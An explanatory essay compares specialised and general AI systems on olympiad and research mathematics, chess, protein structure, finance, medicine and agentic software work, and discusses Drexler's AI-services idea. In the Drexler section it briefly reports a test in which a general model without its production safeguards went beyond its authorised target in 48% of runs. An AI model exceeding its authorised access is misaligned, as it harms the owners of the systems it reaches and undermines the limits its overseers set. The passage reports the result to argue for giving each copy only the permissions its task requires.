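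Separately designed parts also need a common format for exchanging results. If a vision program outputs only "obstacle", a planner can't distinguish a cardboard box from a child. Engineers who build the parts by hand have to anticipate what information each part will need from the others. One training process produced both Claude's internal concepts and the parts of the network that use them, so nobody had to decide in advance that the answer about a spider's legs would depend on the word "spider".

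## How specialised and general systems compare on the same tasks

A developer choosing between a specialised system and a general one can compare them on the same task without knowing how brains work. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of breadth, because the systems usually also differ in age, size and budget. They are still the most direct evidence on whether Sutton is right to favour general methods or LeCun is right to favour specialists.

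### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the 2024 problems, AlphaGeometry 2 on the geometry problem and AlphaProof on the other five.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check every step. Lean displays what has been proved and what remains. A network with 3 billion weights suggests next steps and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a search program tries the most promising steps. The network loses a point for every step, so it learns to produce short proofs. If a step splits the goal into two parts, only the part with the longer proof counts, so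 the network also learns to divide hard problems evenly. A split into parts that need 3 and 8 more steps scores −8, while a split into parts that need 5 and 6 scores −6, although both need 11 steps in total.

The hand-built parts were the search procedure, Lean's rules and a library of human-written mathematics, to which DeepMind added about 100 elementary theorems. The network learned which steps to try. It trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 steps from human proofs, and finally on about 80 million Lean problems. A version of Google's Gemini model produced the Lean problems by translating around a million ordinary ones. Even wrong translations were useful for practice, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The last stage of training took computing time equivalent to about 4,000 of Google's AI chips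 running for 20 days.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean, a formal proof language, by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model, guessed hundreds of answers and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then trained for two to three days on variations of each problem it solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

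Extra computation improved AlphaProof's results, but the gains were small relative to the computation added. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes on one chip per problem and 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem, which is 360,000 times as much computation.

A year later a general model did better without Lean. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Gemini read the official problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit of four and a half hours, and scored 35. The competition's markers graded the proofs but did not examine the system. Some of the preparation was specialised, since Google gave this version extra training on theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some hints about Olympiad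 questions. Luong and Lockhart don't report how much computation the model used, so the shorter time doesn't show that it used less computation. For example, a thousand chips running for four and a half hours would use nearly 190 chip-days.

An experimental OpenAI model reached the same standard that year. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that both models worked entirely in natural language and earned full marks on five problems. In *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview published by the OpenAI investor Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's own team credits general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks that are hard to check automatically.

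General models overtook the specialised provers of 2024, but by then specialised provers had also improved, partly by using language models. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that also reached gold-medal level in 2025. The system uses informal reasoning to propose lemmas, which are intermediate results, and then searches for Lean proofs of them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other Lean systems each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

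### Research mathematics and the role of proof checkers

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, is much harder than olympiad problems, which have known solutions that a clever teenager can find in an afternoon. Each Tier 4 problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.93% in July, or 34 of 41 private problems. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for Astra, which would be 40 of the same 41. OpenAI sells the model, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra also reached a record level on Epoch's own index of mathematical ability.

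These general models score close to the maximum on a test that mathematicians wrote to be difficult. But a correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was valid, because two mistakes can cancel out.

An open problem has no known answer to compare against, so somebody has to check the argument. OpenAI says that Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems before its release, but this leaves unclear how much of the work people did. Among specialised systems, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* notes that Aristotle and another system, AxiomProver, have each translated solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős into Lean. A system that translates a solution into Lean may not have found the solution itself.

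Lean gives a strong guarantee, but only about the statement that someone typed in. Mathematicians have known for centuries that no positive whole numbers satisfy

a<sup>3</sup> + b<sup>3</sup> = c<sup>3</sup>.

If a translator leaves out the word "positive", the formal statement is false, because 0, 1 and 1 satisfy the equation. Lean would correctly accept this counterexample as a disproof, but it would be irrelevant to the original question. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the problem, though that usually means reading a few lines instead of a long proof.

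The saving can be very large. A system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the prize-winning proofs of the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. For 8 dimensions it started from a plan that people had prepared, and for 24 it worked from the original paper. Gauss made both results more certain, but they were already known, so it added no new mathematics.

General models have therefore not made hand-built proof checkers obsolete. A developer could train a network to judge proofs, and that may be the only option for informal arguments, but its approval would be weaker evidence than approval from a proof checker such as Lean. Lean can also provide unlimited, reliable feedback while a network is being trained. The rules of valid proof are built into Lean, and the network learns how to find proofs that satisfy them.

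### Chess

Specialised systems lead most clearly in chess. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Its developers originally wrote the scoring rules by hand, as Deep Blue's did. After DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed such programs by learning only from games against itself, Stockfish's developers kept the search but replaced their scoring rules with a neural network.

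General models were very poor at chess at first. When Saplin tested models of the GPT-4 era against an opponent that moved at random, none of the models won any of its 30 games, while Stockfish won all 1,000 of its games. By August 2025, general models could play recognisable chess. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 in the final of an exhibition tournament, but The Spectator found that such games often began sensibly before the play deteriorated, presumably because the models had memorised openings.

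Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen measured the gap again in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) while building their own chess model, Queen. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) cites two more ratings from their paper.

| System | Training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela chess network, without search | Chess only | 2987 |
| Queen | A small language model joined to the Leela network | 2697 |
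| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 2071 |
| Queen without the Leela network | A small language model | 514 |

If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>).

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a chess rating of 1869 on a leaderboard that Doroshenko (2026) lists in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The Leela network is rated 786 points higher, so it should score about 99% of the available points in games between them. Stockfish is stronger still, but its published rating comes from games against other engines, and ratings from different groups of players aren't comparable.

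The specialist also needs much less computation. The Leela network has 240 million weights and treats the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, so it needs about 31 billion operations per move. A language model with 70 billion weights that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each move would need about 1.4 million billion, or 45,000 times as many.

General models are quickly catching up with people at chess puzzles. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether a model can find the single best move in each of 100 new positions. In December 2025, every leading model scored below 40%, but seven months later The Aggregate Digest reported a score of 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Five experienced players tried about 20 puzzles each, and the best two got 75%. Their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set. Stockfish supplied the correct answers, so the test can't measure how close the models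 are to Stockfish.

Builders can benefit from combining the two designs, as Queen shows. Bhaskar and colleagues used extra layers to connect a language model that can't play chess to the Leela network, which can't write, much as Flamingo's developers did for text and pictures. At first they trained only these layers and new tokens for the squares and pieces, using questions about where pieces stand and where they would stand after several moves. The layers learned which information to pass on, so the researchers didn't have to design a common format by hand.

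In the next stage, Queen explained a position, examined the positions that would follow its best moves, and merged those explanations into a better one, which became training material. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, still 290 points below the chess network inside it. The network alone is therefore better for a player who only wants good moves, but someone who wants to know why a move is good may prefer Queen.

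### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts that shape with a network whose design reflects a lot of knowledge about proteins. It compares the chain with related chains from other species, because two positions that tend to change together in evolution are often in contact. Other parts of the network help keep the predicted distances consistent, so that if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, it doesn't place A far from C. The network learned the rest from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment and put in a public database.

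General language models don't provide a real comparison with AlphaFold on predicting protein structures. Their developers report scores on biology questions, not on predicting the positions of thousands of atoms, and a scientist who wants a structure can have a general model run AlphaFold as a tool. AlphaFold leads because people use it for this task, but that lead is not a measured difference in performance.

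Later protein models are more informative about Sutton's advice. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, did less processing of related chains and dropped many of the components designed for protein geometry, yet covered more kinds of molecule. In 2025 Apple researchers reported competitive results from SimpleFold, which uses the same general kind of layer as a language model. It was trained on millions of structures, most of them predicted by earlier specialised systems, so its data carried some of the knowledge built into those systems. Hand-designed parts are becoming less important, but all these systems are still specialised.

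### Finance and medicine

Chess programs and AlphaFold do things that general models were not trained to do. In fields where the work is mainly text, specialised systems have done much worse.

In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion of general text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, which had no special training in finance. On a test of linked questions about company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names of people and companies. The comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because GPT-4 was probably much larger and certainly more expensive.

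Daniel Jeong and colleagues ran a fairer test in medicine in 2024. They compared medical models with the general models they were built from, so the main difference in each pair was the extra medical training. When each model saw three worked examples before a question, the medical version was significantly better in 12% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38%. The rest were ties, so the extra training usually brought no significant improvement.

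More recent products show a similar pattern. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, compared two AI tools sold to doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models on 1,000 test items. The general models did better, and GPT-5 did best. However, the tests used exam questions and sample conversations rather than real patients, and the clinical tools may be better at things the tests did not measure, such as pointing a doctor to a reliable source.

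General models probably do well here because their training text includes a lot of medicine and finance, and because most questions in these fields also require ordinary reading and arithmetic. Public models haven't been trained on a bank's private records, but the bank can let a general model look them up as needed, which is usually cheaper than training a new model and easier to keep up to date.

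### One model with tools and copies of itself

Most software work requires more than one skill. Someone who fixes a payment page may have to read a customer's complaint, search old code, write a test and explain the change to a manager. Developers now usually give such work to a general model in a harness. The model writes a request to search a file or run a program, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

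Some harnesses also let the model start copies of itself, called subagents. For the payment page, it might start one to find the relevant files and another to write tests. Each subagent gets its own instructions and only the material it needs, then returns its results. If three independent parts take 20 minutes each, running them at the same time can finish the work in about 20 minutes instead of an hour, though the company still pays for all three.

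The measured gain from subagents is modest. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a test of programming and other command-line work. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% alone and 91.9% with subagents, so it failed about a quarter fewer tasks with them. The choice of harness can matter just as much. Claude Mythos 5 scored 84.3% in OpenAI's figures and 88.0% in Anthropic's own harness.

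A better model can also save time without more copies. OpenAI reports that in simulations of everyday computer tasks, Astra succeeded at 72.6% in about 40 minutes each, while Sol succeeded at 65.7% in about 75. Astra isn't cheap, at $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. A job in which it read two million tokens and wrote 100,000 would cost $25 at those rates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that customers should look at the price of a finished task instead. If failures are obvious and attempts are independent, that price is

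cost per attempt / success rate.

A $5 attempt that works half the time costs $10 per success, while an $8 attempt that works 90% of the time costs about $8.90. This calculation leaves out the harm from failures that nobody notices, which may outweigh the money spent on attempts.

A model with subagents has general weights and a modular organisation. One training process produced all its abilities, but during a job each copy has a limited task and limited information. These modules are temporary, so the model can divide the next job differently. The arrangement is much more like a firm that moves its employees between projects than like Fodor's innate, sealed-off systems.

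The copies also share weaknesses. If three independent reviewers each miss a kind of fault 10% of the time, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But three copies of one model may overlook a fault for the same reason, in which case the team misses it nearly as often as one copy would. A builder who wants an independent check can use a different model or a conventional program that tests the code.

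### Drexler's AI services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler expected general AI to take the form of a growing collection of services, rather than the single agent with its own long-term goals that many writers expected. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Developing new services would itself become an automated service. The collection, which he called comprehensive AI services, would be general even if no single service was, because it could produce new systems as customers needed them.

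Part of Drexler's prediction has come true. Companies buy AI largely as a service for particular jobs, and a model that runs AlphaFold or a proof checker is using a specialised service. AI systems now do a good deal of the programming for new AI products. Drexler also expected people to get general capability without first building a machine with goals of its own, and a chatbot that responds only to requests fits that description fairly well.

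But Drexler expected more variety among the parts than builders have needed. The same model can translate the document, write the circuit's control software and coordinate both jobs, so one broad system now supplies many of the services he imagined as separate. He allowed for services with broad knowledge, so the difference is one of degree, but it is still large because building and maintaining one model is different work from building thousands.

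The difference also affects what a builder can guarantee. A translation program with no network access can't break into another company's computers. A copy of a general model assigned to translate may know how to, and only its training, instructions and harness limits prevent it. In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI reports 0% for Astra. Even a perfect score on such a test gives less assurance than using a component that can't reach the target. Builders can recover some of the safety Drexler describes by giving each copy only the tools and permissions its task requires.

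### Which conditions favour which design

Specialised systems do best when the goal is fixed and the builder has either plenty of suitable data or a program that can generate it. Chess has exact rules and a clear result, so a network can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. Lean provides similarly exact rules and clear results for proofs. A fixed goal also makes it worthwhile to train a small network once and run it millions of times, especially where it has to answer in milliseconds.

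General models work better when the customer describes the goal in words and may change it halfway through, when there are too few examples to train a specialised model, or when the task crosses subjects, as most office work does. In those cases a specialised model's efficiency doesn't make up for its narrowness, because someone has to notice every request that falls outside its field.

The need for guarantees favours combining general and specialised systems. A general model can propose a proof, a program or a medical dose, and a small hand-written checker can reject anything that breaks a rule. This works only for requirements that somebody can state exactly. The checker can confirm that a dose is below the legal maximum, but not that the doctor was right to prescribe the drug.

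The record supports Sutton's view of hand-written knowledge fairly well. Stockfish's developers dropped the scoring rules they had written, protein models have dropped specialised components, and general language models overtook a prover that had taken 80,000 chip-days of specialised training. The record doesn't support the stronger view that everything hand-built eventually limits performance. Stockfish still searches with a procedure people designed, and mathematicians want Lean because its rules don't change with training.

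LeCun's side is right that a specialist can remain far ahead on a task like chess even as general models improve at almost everything. But evidence from medicine and finance counts against the wider claim that builders should prefer specialists, even though it should have been easy to confirm in those fields. There are hints that a general model's strength in one subject can limit its strength in another. Lee reports that Astra leads Epoch's mathematics index but scores 164 on its software engineering index, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. Companies' choices about what to train on could explain this just as well as any limit on what one network can hold.

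Testing Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction about specialists requires equal total computation, which none of these comparisons had. The medical pairs came closest to such a test in design, and there the specialists mostly did no better than the general models. Leela's lead over Gemini doesn't settle the question in favour of LeCun's side either, because Google didn't build Gemini to be a chess engine.
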